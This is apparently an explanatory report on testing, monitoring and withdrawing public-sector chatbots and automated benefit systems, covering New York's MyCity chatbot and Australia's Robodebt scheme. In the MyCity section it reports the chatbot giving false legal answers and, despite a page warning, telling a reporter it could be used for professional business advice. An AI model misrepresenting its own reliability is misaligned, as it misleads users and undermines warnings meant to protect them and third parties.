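| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

On individual taxes, staff accuracy ranges from 17% to 93% depending on the questions. A chatbot that answered 90% of the auditors' questions correctly would be far better than the staff. But only about 20% of the calls that staff answer are general, and the chatbot can't answer the rest because it has no access to people's accounts. The figures for recorded general questions are also imprecise, since each probably comes from about ten calls.

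A minister who says that a chatbot is more accurate than officials needs results for both on the same questions. To get them, an agency could give 200 real questions to the chatbot and have test callers ask the helpline the same ones. Graders would then mark written versions of both sets of answers without knowing which is which. Callers and chatbot users would need to start with the same facts and answer follow-up questions the same way, because a good official often gets the answer right by asking for more information.

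Doing better than the staff isn't enough to justify a launch if the staff do badly. A chatbot that answered 40% of individual tax questions correctly would beat the officials in the auditors' calls and still mislead most people. Some of its users would otherwise have read the official page, so the agency should also compare the chatbot with the website.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose an agency tests two chatbots on the same 1,000 questions about the heating allowance. Fifty of the questions come from eligible people in unusual circumstances, such as the widow on the canal boat. Every wrong answer wastes time worth 5 to the person asking. A wrong answer to one of the 50 also persuades the person not to claim, so she loses the winter's allowance of 250.

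| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 950 common questions | 852 | 888 |
| Right on 50 unusual questions | 48 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of wasted time | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Allowance lost | 2 × 250 = 500 | 38 × 250 = 9,500 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 10,000 |

System B does ten times as much harm as System A, but it gets 93% of common questions right against A's 90%, so an official who tried both on common questions would probably choose B.

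A system with a higher overall score could still be the worse choice. Suppose system C is 95% accurate, but 10 of its 50 errors make someone lose the allowance. Its total harm is 50 × 5 + 10 × 250, or 2,750, almost three times that of system A. C would be the better choice only if the harm to a person of losing the allowance were less than about 31.

Setting the weights requires judgment, because money is only part of the harm. Losing 250 is worse for someone living on 1,100 a month than for someone with savings, and an error that takes a year to discover is worse than one that the person can correct by reading the next web page. Officials and advice charities should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results. They can then vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes. The ranking of A and B never changes, because both make 100 errors and A makes fewer serious ones.

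### Setting the pass mark

An agency can turn these calculations into conditions that the chatbot must meet before it opens:

- Overall accuracy on a random sample of questions reaches a minimum, such as 88%.
- Expected harm stays below a limit, such as 2,000 for every 1,000 questions.
- Each high-stakes topic and each group of rare cases reaches its own minimum, such as 90%.
- On the same questions, the chatbot does no more harm than the helpline or the website.

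System B meets the first condition but fails the second and third. System A appears to meet the first three, but 50 unusual questions are too few to be sure. Even if they are a random sample of such questions, 2 errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 12%, or 88% correct, which is below the 90% minimum. With 4 errors in 100, the upper limit would fall to about 9%, and System A would pass.

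If a chatbot fails on one topic, the agency can still open it for others. It could answer questions about passports and driving licences, for example, but not capital gains tax until it passes the test on that topic. The CRA did a version of this in March 2025 when it started with only personal income tax, although that is a demanding topic to start with. The chatbot needs a fresh test on each topic before that topic opens, including questions that approach it indirectly.

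Graders also have to count omissions. In the auditors' calls, 56% of the answers about benefits were accurate but only 33% were complete, so staff often gave accurate answers that left out something the caller needed. If the missing information would have changed what the person did, the omission should count as much as a false statement. For example, a landlord who never learns that she can deduct her actual expenses instead of the £1,000 allowance may pay too much tax, even if everything she read was true. The grader should also mark the first sentence separately, because some people will read no further. The reply about the heating payment would have failed on its first sentence.

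Agencies also need to check their evaluators. The CRA's evaluators rated every call about business taxes in the auditors' sample as accurate and complete. When the auditors reviewed the same calls, they found 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator assessed only one of an agent's answers and passed the call, although the other answers were wrong. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a Treasury inspector found the American tax authority's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable.

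An accuracy figure is more informative when published with the number of answers experts checked. Canada.ca (2025), the Canadian government's main website, reports both for a separate service called AI Answers. Accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7% over three trials, and experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions. But the service grew from 2 web pages to 112 over the same period, so some of the improvement could come from later users asking different kinds of questions.

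### Which questions to send elsewhere

Refusing to answer has a cost as well. Suppose a handoff costs the person 5 for a phone call, and the official always gives the right answer. A wrong answer about eligibility costs 255, made up of the allowance and the wasted time. If p is the chance that the chatbot is wrong, it should answer only when

255 × p < 5

The chatbot should hand over any eligibility question that it has more than about a 2% chance of getting wrong. When an error costs only 5, the chatbot may as well answer, since a call also costs 5.

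Officials also make mistakes, which changes the result. If they are wrong 10% of the time, a handoff costs 5 + 255 × 10%, or 30.50, and the chatbot should answer if its own chance of error is below about 12%. An agency needs to know how accurate its officials are to set this limit sensibly.

Many questions don't need a language model or an official. If the answer depends on a few amounts, a calculator can ask for them and apply the rule, provided someone has checked its code against the law. The questions from the launch tests and the CRA's records could go to different places:

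| Question | Where to send it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will a pay rise end my tax-free childcare? | A calculator that asks for each parent's income | The limit is a fixed amount |
| Must I give back my heating payment? | A calculator that asks for total taxable income | The threshold is a fixed amount |
| Will I owe tax if I give my sister a house? | An official or a tax adviser | The answer depends on the property's value and history |
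| How can I reduce inheritance tax? | An approved summary of the rules, with no recommendation | The rules are public, but the choice is personal |
| Has my tax return arrived? | An official or online account | The chatbot cannot see the person's records |

The language model then recognises the type of question and collects the facts, but it can still make mistakes. If it entered the £33,000 from the question about the heating payment as the person's total income, the calculator would give a wrong answer even though its rules were correct. The calculator should therefore ask for total income in its own words and show the figure for the person to confirm.

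GOV.UK Chat already sorts questions in this way, so it could add destinations to its fixed responses. When the pilots ended, it could not pass users to an official, although some wanted to speak to an adviser with access to their information. The Government Digital Service is working on handing people over to departments within the same chat. Western Standard reported that users of the CRA's chatbot also often asked for a live agent, and that the chatbot struggled with common questions such as whether the agency had received a tax return.

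A handoff helps only if somebody answers. In 2024–25, people who asked to speak to a CRA agent waited 31 minutes on average, and the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. Transferring a chatbot user to a queue like that may amount to a refusal. Before launch, the agency should estimate how many handoffs to expect and make sure it has enough staff to answer them. It should also give the agent the chatbot conversation so that the person doesn't have to start again.

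### Whether a disclaimer changes what people do

GOV.UK Chat tells people that it can make mistakes and asks them to double-check its answers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) calls the tool experimental and warns that AI can confidently present false information as fact. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* similarly tells users not to treat answers from the agency's chatbot as professional tax or legal advice.

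There is little evidence that such warnings change behaviour. Users in the British pilots expected them and appreciated features, such as links, that made checking easy, but the published results don't show how many people checked an answer or noticed an error. According to Computer Weekly, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of an error or because they trust the system more than their own judgment.

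A general warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help people tell which ones to check. People also have less reason to check when the answer is "no". They may close the app, whereas people who are told they qualify will probably visit the official page to apply, and may see the conditions there.

Even a fairly effective warning would leave most of the harm. Suppose 30% of the people who get a wrong answer from system B open the link, and half of those notice the mistake in time to avoid any loss. That prevents 15% of the harm and reduces the total from 10,000 to 8,500, still far above system A's 1,000 with no warning. The official page may not help in a rare case either, since the widow would find nothing about canal boats on a page that covers only the usual rule.

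An agency can test its warning before launch by giving volunteers invented circumstances and a mixture of right and wrong answers. It would show the warning to a random half of them and ask everyone what they would do next. A useful warning makes people more likely to reject the wrong answers without making them abandon the right ones. The test should include people who depend on benefits and people who find official language difficult, because they may respond differently from the volunteers who usually try out government apps.

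The same test could compare the general warning with an answer that states the condition itself. On the heating payment, the chatbot could begin, "You can keep it if your total taxable income, including any savings interest, is £35,000 or less." A pensioner who reads only that sentence still learns which figure to check.

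## Detecting failures in operation and withdrawing the service

A chatbot can pass its tests at launch and start giving wrong answers later, when its model, its sources or the law changes. It can also launch with errors that nobody tested for. New York City's MyCity chatbot had both problems, and it stayed online for more than 22 months after journalists reported its mistakes.

### The MyCity chatbot

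Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 to help people start and run businesses. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines.

On 29 March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported a series of wrong answers from the city's chatbot. A housing lawyer then tried the chatbot herself and got the last wrong answer in this table.

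| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no rule forbids it | No |
| Is there a limit on residential rents? | No | Yes, for many rent-stabilised homes |

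The cash rule had been in effect for three years when the chatbot opened. The city's consumer agency, DCWP, adopted regulations under a 2020 law, and its *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* (2020) gives their effective date as 8 October 2020. The chatbot also missed a more recent change. The magazine Entrepreneur asked whether businesses had to display the full price of an item, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, although a law had required it since February 2024.

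The answers also varied. The Markup reports that the chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but gave the wrong answer to all ten staff members who asked the same question.

Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. THE CITY, a local news site that worked on the investigation, reports that the chatbot's page soon carried a stronger warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the day after Adams defended the chatbot, it suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

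That summer the city replaced the underlying model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. It also added a message for questions outside the chatbot's scope, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). In March 2025 the city widened the scope by adding material from 311, its telephone information service.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. When asked about business waste, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered one about a "5 year old kid".

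New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced the end of the chatbot at a press conference on 28 January 2026, as part of his response to the city's budget gap. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. *Mayor Mamdani Details “Adams Budget Crisis”* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the gap at $12 billion over two years. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of that, and Mamdani acknowledged that ending the chatbot would not close the gap. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, but that its running cost was unclear.

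By 4 February the chatbot was offline. Vice (2026) quotes the notice that replaced it, which said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the press reports and suggested that closing the chatbot could save money. Nobody involved has described a safety threshold that the chatbot failed.

### The case for improving it in public

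Adams argued that letting users find faults is how developers improve new technology. His technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said in citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024) that more than 70% of calls to 311 are only requests for information, so a chatbot that answered some of them would free staff for urgent problems. The city started with business questions to test the idea on a small scale. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

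Public use reveals some faults that testers miss. Few testers would think to swap "kid" and "5 year old", for example. But anyone with a list of the city's main business rules could have asked about cash, tips and vouchers before launch.

The chatbot also put people who never used it at risk. If a landlord read the warning, used the chatbot anyway and turned away a tenant because of its answer, the tenant bore a risk that only the landlord had accepted. The Markup acknowledged that it is hard to know whether anyone acted on the false answers. The actual harm could therefore be anything from none to a great deal.

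A public test also needs an end date and a standard to meet. City officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The British government, by contrast, ran GOV.UK Chat in limited pilots and published results before opening it to all users of its app.

The MyCity chatbot appears to have taken little work off 311. People asked it just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day. The city could have tested the chatbot more safely by giving it to 311 staff, who could check each answer before reading it to a caller.

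### Which controls would have caught the errors

Most of the published errors were detectable before launch or on a known date afterwards:

| Error | Control | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, tips and vouchers | Test questions written from the law | Before October 2023 |
| One correct answer on vouchers among many wrong ones | The same question asked 20 times | Before October 2023 |
| Card surcharges | A list of coming changes in the law, with a test for each | February 2024 |
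| The chatbot recommends itself for professional advice | Regression tests after the change to the warning | Early April 2024 |
| Different answers about business waste | Repeated questions after every update | Before the wider scope opened in March 2025 |

The chatbot claimed that "there are no regulations" on accepting cash and "no restrictions" on rent. A guardrail against unsupported claims that no rule exists would also have helped, and would probably have stopped both answers.

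Monitoring for a fall in accuracy would not have caught the error about cash, because the chatbot appears to have been wrong about it from the start. The agency needs good tests at launch to know whether the chatbot's initial accuracy is acceptable.

The city has published little about its own tests. For 2023 it gave the auditors a one-page summary, which lacked the detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The city disagreed with the auditors' recommendation for structured testing and said it already did such tests.

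### What to monitor

The most informative check is to have an expert read a random sample of real conversations each week and grade the answers against the law. New York's system received 2,200 questions in two months, few enough for the city to check every answer. An official spending five minutes on each would have needed about 20 hours a week.

A busier service needs two samples of its answers: a random one to estimate the error rate, and a second drawn from the riskiest answers. The riskiest answers include any "no" to a question about eligibility, any claim that no rule applies, and any answer on a topic where the law has just changed. Each sample needs its own score, as with the test questions.

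Along with the conversation, each log entry should record the model version, the instructions, the passages retrieved and the as-of date. With only the conversation, the reviewer can tell that an answer was wrong, but may be unable to tell whether the search, the source or the model caused the error.

Agencies also need to keep logs long enough to search them after a failure is reported. After the press reports, the city searched for every instance of the reported questions, and Fraser said it found very few. But the chatbot's page had said that the city deleted most data within 30 days, so the search may have covered only about a month. The count also measured only how often people asked those questions, not how well the chatbot answered them.

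A program can immediately count the questions that the chatbot declines or hands to an official, so their share can reveal problems faster than graded answers. A sudden rise may mean that the search has stopped finding pages. In one weekly report, New York officials found that their chatbot had not answered 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered.

A sudden fall in the share of questions a chatbot hands over to staff can be more dangerous than a rise. Suppose the share is normally 12% and drops to 4% after a change of model. Managers may welcome the saving in staff time, but the new model could be guessing at answers to questions the old one would have handed over. The agency should track the rates by topic and have an expert read the new model's answers to those questions.

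The regression tests should run after every change to the model, the instructions, the search, the sources or the law. They should also run weekly when nothing seems to have changed, since a supplier can alter a model without changing its name. New York kept updating the chatbot's data, and the auditors thought these updates might explain some of its inconsistent answers. Caputo proposes that the law require an agency to follow a formal procedure before using any update to an AI system that in effect amends the rule the system applies.

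### How to calculate an accuracy figure

New York's officials and auditors calculated different accuracy rates for the chatbot from the same data. The city claimed more than 95%, but the auditors found that it had divided accurate answers by recorded question-and-response pairs instead of by all questions asked. Dividing by all questions asked, the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The city's figure also left out answers that its reviewers had marked "room for improvement".

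An agency should choose its definition of accuracy before it collects any data. The share of given answers that are right and the share of all questions answered correctly are both useful measures, but an alarm is useful only if it uses the same one throughout.

### Why an overall alarm misses a broken law

Suppose a chatbot normally answers 90% of questions correctly, the figure that LBC reported for GOV.UK Chat, and the agency grades 500 each week. The weekly score will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

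√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

Many monitoring systems set an alarm at three standard errors below the usual score. With a usual score of 90% and a standard error of 1.34 percentage points, that threshold is about 86%. Weekly checks would then produce a false alarm about once in ten years.

Now suppose a new law changes the answers to five of the 500 questions, and the chatbot still applies the old law. If it answered all five correctly before, the number of correct answers falls from 450 to 445, and the score to 89%. This drop is too small to set off the alarm, which would require the chatbot to lose 21 correct answers.

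A more sensitive alarm doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of two standard errors, or 87.3%, still misses the five errors and causes a false alarm about once a year. To put the three-standard-error threshold at 89%, the agency would have to grade 8,100 questions a week.

The five questions need a separate test. If the chatbot had an ordinary 10% chance of error on each, independently of the others, it would get all five wrong only once in 100,000 tries, so an official who saw a score of zero would know at once that something had broken. She should investigate even one failure, because each question has a known answer and the law has just changed.

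The standard error also assumes a new random sample each week, so it suits graded conversations better than regression tests. A regression set repeats the same questions, so the tester can compare results question by question. A list of every answer that changed from right to wrong would include all five, whatever the total. If answers vary from run to run, she can repeat the changed questions 20 times to tell a real fault from chance.

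### Why complaints miss the worst errors

In July and August 2025, 70 people rated the MyCity chatbot's answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of them were dissatisfied. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The city preferred to divide the 50 by all the chatbot's responses, which gave about 2.25%. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because about 97% of the questions drew no rating and people may rate an accurate answer badly if they dislike it.

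People may also be happy with a wrong answer. A landlord who doesn't want tenants with vouchers would probably give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells him he can refuse them, and the tenant he turns away never sees the conversation.

People wrongly told that they don't qualify are also easy to miss, because few of them discover the mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 100 eligible people that they don't qualify for the heating allowance, and wrongly tells 100 ineligible people that they do. The ineligible people apply, the agency refuses them, and 90 discover the mistake. Most of the eligible people never apply, and only five later learn that they could have. If a third of the people who discover a mistake complain, the agency receives about 30 complaints from the ineligible group and about two from the eligible group.

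A team that relies on complaints would then make the chatbot more cautious about saying "yes", which could deprive even more eligible people of the allowance. To find wrong refusals, reviewers have to read a sample of "no" answers whether or not anyone complains. The agency can also ask some users for permission to call them later and check their eligibility properly.

Some people complain to organisations other than the agency. The head of a New York restaurant association told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to errors in the chatbot. An agency should give trade associations, unions, tenant groups and advice charities a direct way to report wrong answers, and tell them what it did about each report.

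### Choosing how much to withdraw

Shutting down the whole service is sometimes excessive, but leaving it unchanged while a team works on a fix exposes more people to the error. An agency can agree on a series of responses before launch:

| Response | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | One official page is wrong, and the chatbot repeats it | Old copies of the page remain in the search index |
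| Block the topic | A confirmed error could cost someone income, a home or a job, or the law has changed and the tests have not passed | Reworded questions get past the block |
| Require human review | Errors continue on a topic, but officials reliably catch them | Officials approve drafts without checking them |
| Revert to an earlier version | Errors began after a change, and the earlier version passes today's tests | The earlier version restores stale law |
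| Shut down | Serious errors affect several unrelated topics, the cause is unknown, or a smaller measure has failed | People lose correct answers as well |

The agency can combine these measures. If correcting a page takes a day, the agency should block the topic until the correction is made. For a public chatbot, human review means that an official approves each answer before the user sees it, which is practical only for topics with few questions.

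Reverting to an earlier version of the system can undo updates to the rules. Suppose the agency updates the income limit for the heating allowance on 1 January and installs a new model on 10 January, and the new model makes errors. Restoring the whole system as it stood in December would bring back the old income limit. The agency should restore the old model but keep the current sources, and run the regression tests on that combination before it goes live.

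A topic block can take effect quickly, but people may distrust it if nobody explains it. The United States government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including one about the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. An agency should publish a short list of blocked topics, giving the date of each block, the reason for it and the official who approved it.

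Under the rules in the table, New York would have had grounds to shut down its chatbot on 29 March 2024. The errors that day covered housing, employment, consumer rights and funeral services, and nobody had explained their cause. The city could have left the search page and links in place, then reopened the chatbot one topic at a time as each topic passed its tests.

### Who can stop the service, and what replaces it

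One named official should have the authority to block a topic or shut down the service without waiting for a minister or a committee. She needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and both should practise using the controls before launch. The agency should judge her on whether each decision was reasonable at the time, because an official who expects punishment for every unnecessary shutdown will wait too long.

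Australia's employment department took about four months to pause its cancellations after draft advice that they might be unlawful, which shows why this authority matters.

It was also unclear who could answer for the MyCity chatbot. In citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), a witness from the city's technology office said he was not the tool's "business owner". He could not describe the tests before launch or say whether the chatbot had access to changes in policy, and he said the business owners had to judge how effective it was. Someone else in the city government may have been able to answer, but the council did not get an answer at the hearing.

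The official can stop the service more easily if people can get answers another way. New York already had 311, one of the country's largest information lines, and 35 more calls a day would probably have made little difference to it. An agency with a busier chatbot needs to plan for the extra calls. If the chatbot receives 2,000 questions a week and 30% of them become ten-minute phone calls, the agency needs 100 hours of staff time a week, or about three full-time officials.

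The staff who take over from the chatbot also need the right answers. If an outdated page caused the chatbot's error, officials reading from the same page will repeat it. When the agency issues a notice blocking a topic, it should therefore send that notice to the call centre at the same time, with the correct rule if known.

### Whether officials catch the system's errors

Human review works only if reviewers notice mistakes, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases that its software had referred to an investigator.

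Staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Having other information about each family probably helped them. An official who sees only a chatbot's draft has much less to compare it with.

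Officials may defer to software no more than they would to a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them more wary. People can also trust a human expert too much, so the result doesn't show that officials would catch most errors.

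Reviewers who read each conversation on its own can miss inconsistent answers, because they don't see that someone else got a different answer to the same question. New York's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by asking simple questions repeatedly.

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding drafts with known errors to their queue. If they catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The software must remove these drafts after review so that none reaches a claimant. Some of the errors should involve rare cases and recent changes in the law, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss these.

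Suppose a system drafts 1,000 replies and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of these, but they also change 2% of the 900 correct replies into wrong ones. That leaves 40 + 18, or 58 wrong replies. Review has removed less than half of the errors and raised accuracy only to 94.2%, so an agency that requires 98% should block the topic rather than rely on review.

### Legal duties to monitor and stop

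The European Union's AI Act generally treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 26 requires the authority to monitor the system, give competent people the power to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. An authority that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator. Article 14 requires a design that lets the overseers interrupt the system and helps them stay aware that they tend to rely on it too much.

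These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Caputo notes that it directs agencies to accelerate that use. It also requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using any such system they cannot bring into compliance. The memorandum allows waivers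 and exempts some pilots of limited scale and duration, so an agency should check whether a long-running "beta" still qualifies.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to monitor the results of their systems on a schedule for unintended outcomes and compliance with the law. For systems at the two highest of its four impact levels, it also requires that a person make the final decision and that the department have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable.

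A chatbot like New York's could fall outside the European, American and Canadian rules. It gave information and did not assess anyone's eligibility, so it would probably not be high-risk under the European rules. The American memorandum doesn't bind cities, and the Canadian directive excludes chatbots that only direct the public to government websites. An agency that runs such a chatbot may have no specific legal duty to monitor or stop it unless the agency writes one into its own policy or its contract with the supplier.

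## Correcting past errors and settling who bears the loss

Stopping a faulty system prevents new errors but leaves its earlier decisions in force. An incorrect debt stays on a claimant's record until someone cancels it, and the agency may keep deducting repayments from her benefits until then. Australia had to undo more than half a million debts raised under a scheme known as Robodebt, and it was still arranging compensation in 2026.

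### How averaging created false debts

The agency now called Services Australia ran the Robodebt scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how it worked. The agency took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, she had to explain why. If she didn't give enough information, the agency treated the averages as her real earnings and demanded money back.

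Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student works for five fortnights over the summer, earns $2,600 in each and claims nothing. She then claims for the other 21 fortnights of the year, when she has no work, and correctly reports no earnings. Her tax record shows earnings of $13,000 for the year.

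| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $400 |
| Benefit due over 21 fortnights | $12,600 | $8,400 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,200 |

The average would be accurate only if she had earned $500 in every fortnight. Michigan's unemployment software made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

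Officials had used income averages before Robodebt, but only as a last resort. Manthorpe (2021), who reviewed the scheme's repair as Commonwealth Ombudsman in *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program*, explains that the agency used to investigate about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases a year and could demand records from employers. Under Robodebt it mostly stopped using that power and left claimants to explain any mismatch in their income records. It also checked income as far back as 2010–11, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

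### Why the debts had no legal basis

Australian law assesses entitlement to these benefits fortnight by fortnight. The youth allowance rule quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) counts income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". An annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A person also owes a debt under the law only if she received money she was not entitled to. In court submissions for one claimant, Victoria Legal Aid called the agency's conclusion speculative because it relied on income over a legally irrelevant period.

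The government accepted this in November 2019, when it agreed to court orders declaring that averaged tax data could not establish that another claimant, Ms Amato, owed a debt. The data could still have justified asking her a question.

### What happened to the warnings

Government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began. Beach quotes the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, on the early warnings. An Australian Senate account records the committee's 2017 recommendation.

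| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law | Officials kept developing the plan |
| February 2015 | A minute told ministers that the law would need to change | The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| During the scheme | Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The agency continued to use it |
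| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommended a pause | The government did not adopt the recommendation |

The Royal Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. The Commission also found that the Department of Social Services had been involved in deceiving the Ombudsman during an earlier investigation, so outside oversight was weaker than it appeared.

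A tribunal that cancels one person's debt doesn't cancel anyone else's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. An agency could go further and search for similar cases whenever it loses an appeal because of a rule in its software.

### Repairing the decisions

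Robodebt produced at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, and the government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Services Australia's experience suggests this order for a repair:

1. Establish when the fault began and ended, and which versions of the system had it.
2. Pause recovery for everyone who might be affected.
3. Find the affected people from the agency's own records.
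4. Recalculate or cancel each decision.
5. Notify people and pay them without waiting for an appeal.
6. Check the correction on unusual cases.

An agency can easily set the period it searches for past errors too narrowly. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for its staff, lists four successive names for the process. The earliest version was manual, so a search limited to the online systems would have missed it. In February 2020 the agency added debts from before the online launch and others its first search had missed, which led it to more than 97,000 further averaged debts.

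Services Australia stopped collecting each averaged debt only after an official had classified it, which took months. The agency said its software could not freeze these debts separately from others. Manthorpe thought it should have frozen them all, because briefly pausing a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an unlawful one. Meanwhile, the debts prevented some people from getting an advance on their benefits. As of September 2020, the agency had identified 5,833 people who had kept repaying averaged debts through their own bank arrangements.

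Finding the debts was slow because the system had no field showing which ones relied on averages. Officials looked for identical earnings in consecutive fortnights, a sign of averaging because casual workers' pay usually varies. They started with debts where at least 90% of the period showed this pattern, then read the files by hand. The count rose from about 470,000 debts in May 2020 to 525,648 in August, or roughly 70% of all debts under the programme. The agency estimated it might still have missed 2,000 to 6,000, and by October it had found 113 of them.

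The government cancelled the debts that still relied on averages instead of recalculating them. It refunded repayments in full, including interest and recovery fees, and Austaxpolicy's *Australian government to refund 721 million in robo debts* puts the total at $721 million. People therefore did not have to find old payslips, though the government probably also cancelled some real overpayments. The agency could still raise a new debt for the same period from better evidence, and Manthorpe urged it to tell people so.

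Australia handled another error, income apportionment, less generously. Officials had divided the pay on a payslip between benefit fortnights without knowing which days the person had worked. Instructions released through Right to Know's *LEX 76259* tell staff to recalculate such debts when someone seeks a review, using daily earnings where records exist. The High Court ruled in 2026 that if nobody can tell when a person earned the money, it counts in the fortnight she received it (The Lawyer Mag, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*). People can also apply for a payment under a separate scheme, but it doesn't remove the debt, according to a CSMC fact sheet (2026).

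For six months after the government stopped averaging, Services Australia had a short message on its website but did not directly tell people what it was doing about their debts. It communicated better once the government had decided on refunds. From July 2020 it wrote to current claimants and paid them automatically, while former claimants had to confirm their bank details. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* (2025), a very small number of people were still waiting because the agency lacked their details. A refund can also come too late for the person owed it. SBS's *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reports that about 2,700 people died before the agency discovered an unrelated error in its deductions.

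Staff guidance from August 2020 excluded people from the correction if they had appealed to a tribunal and lost, even though the tribunal had ruled before the government changed its position. This affected about 2,000 debts and about 1,400 people, who were worse off than if they had never appealed. The agency later began to review their cases individually. Before sending any letters, an agency should test its correction on cases where the person lost an appeal, had several debts, went bankrupt, closed their bank account or died.

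### The settlements

A refund returns the money but doesn't compensate someone who went without it for years. In 2021 the government settled a class action for $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain claimants plus legal costs. Documents the Royal Commission later made public supported a more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled that claim without a trial, and the court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

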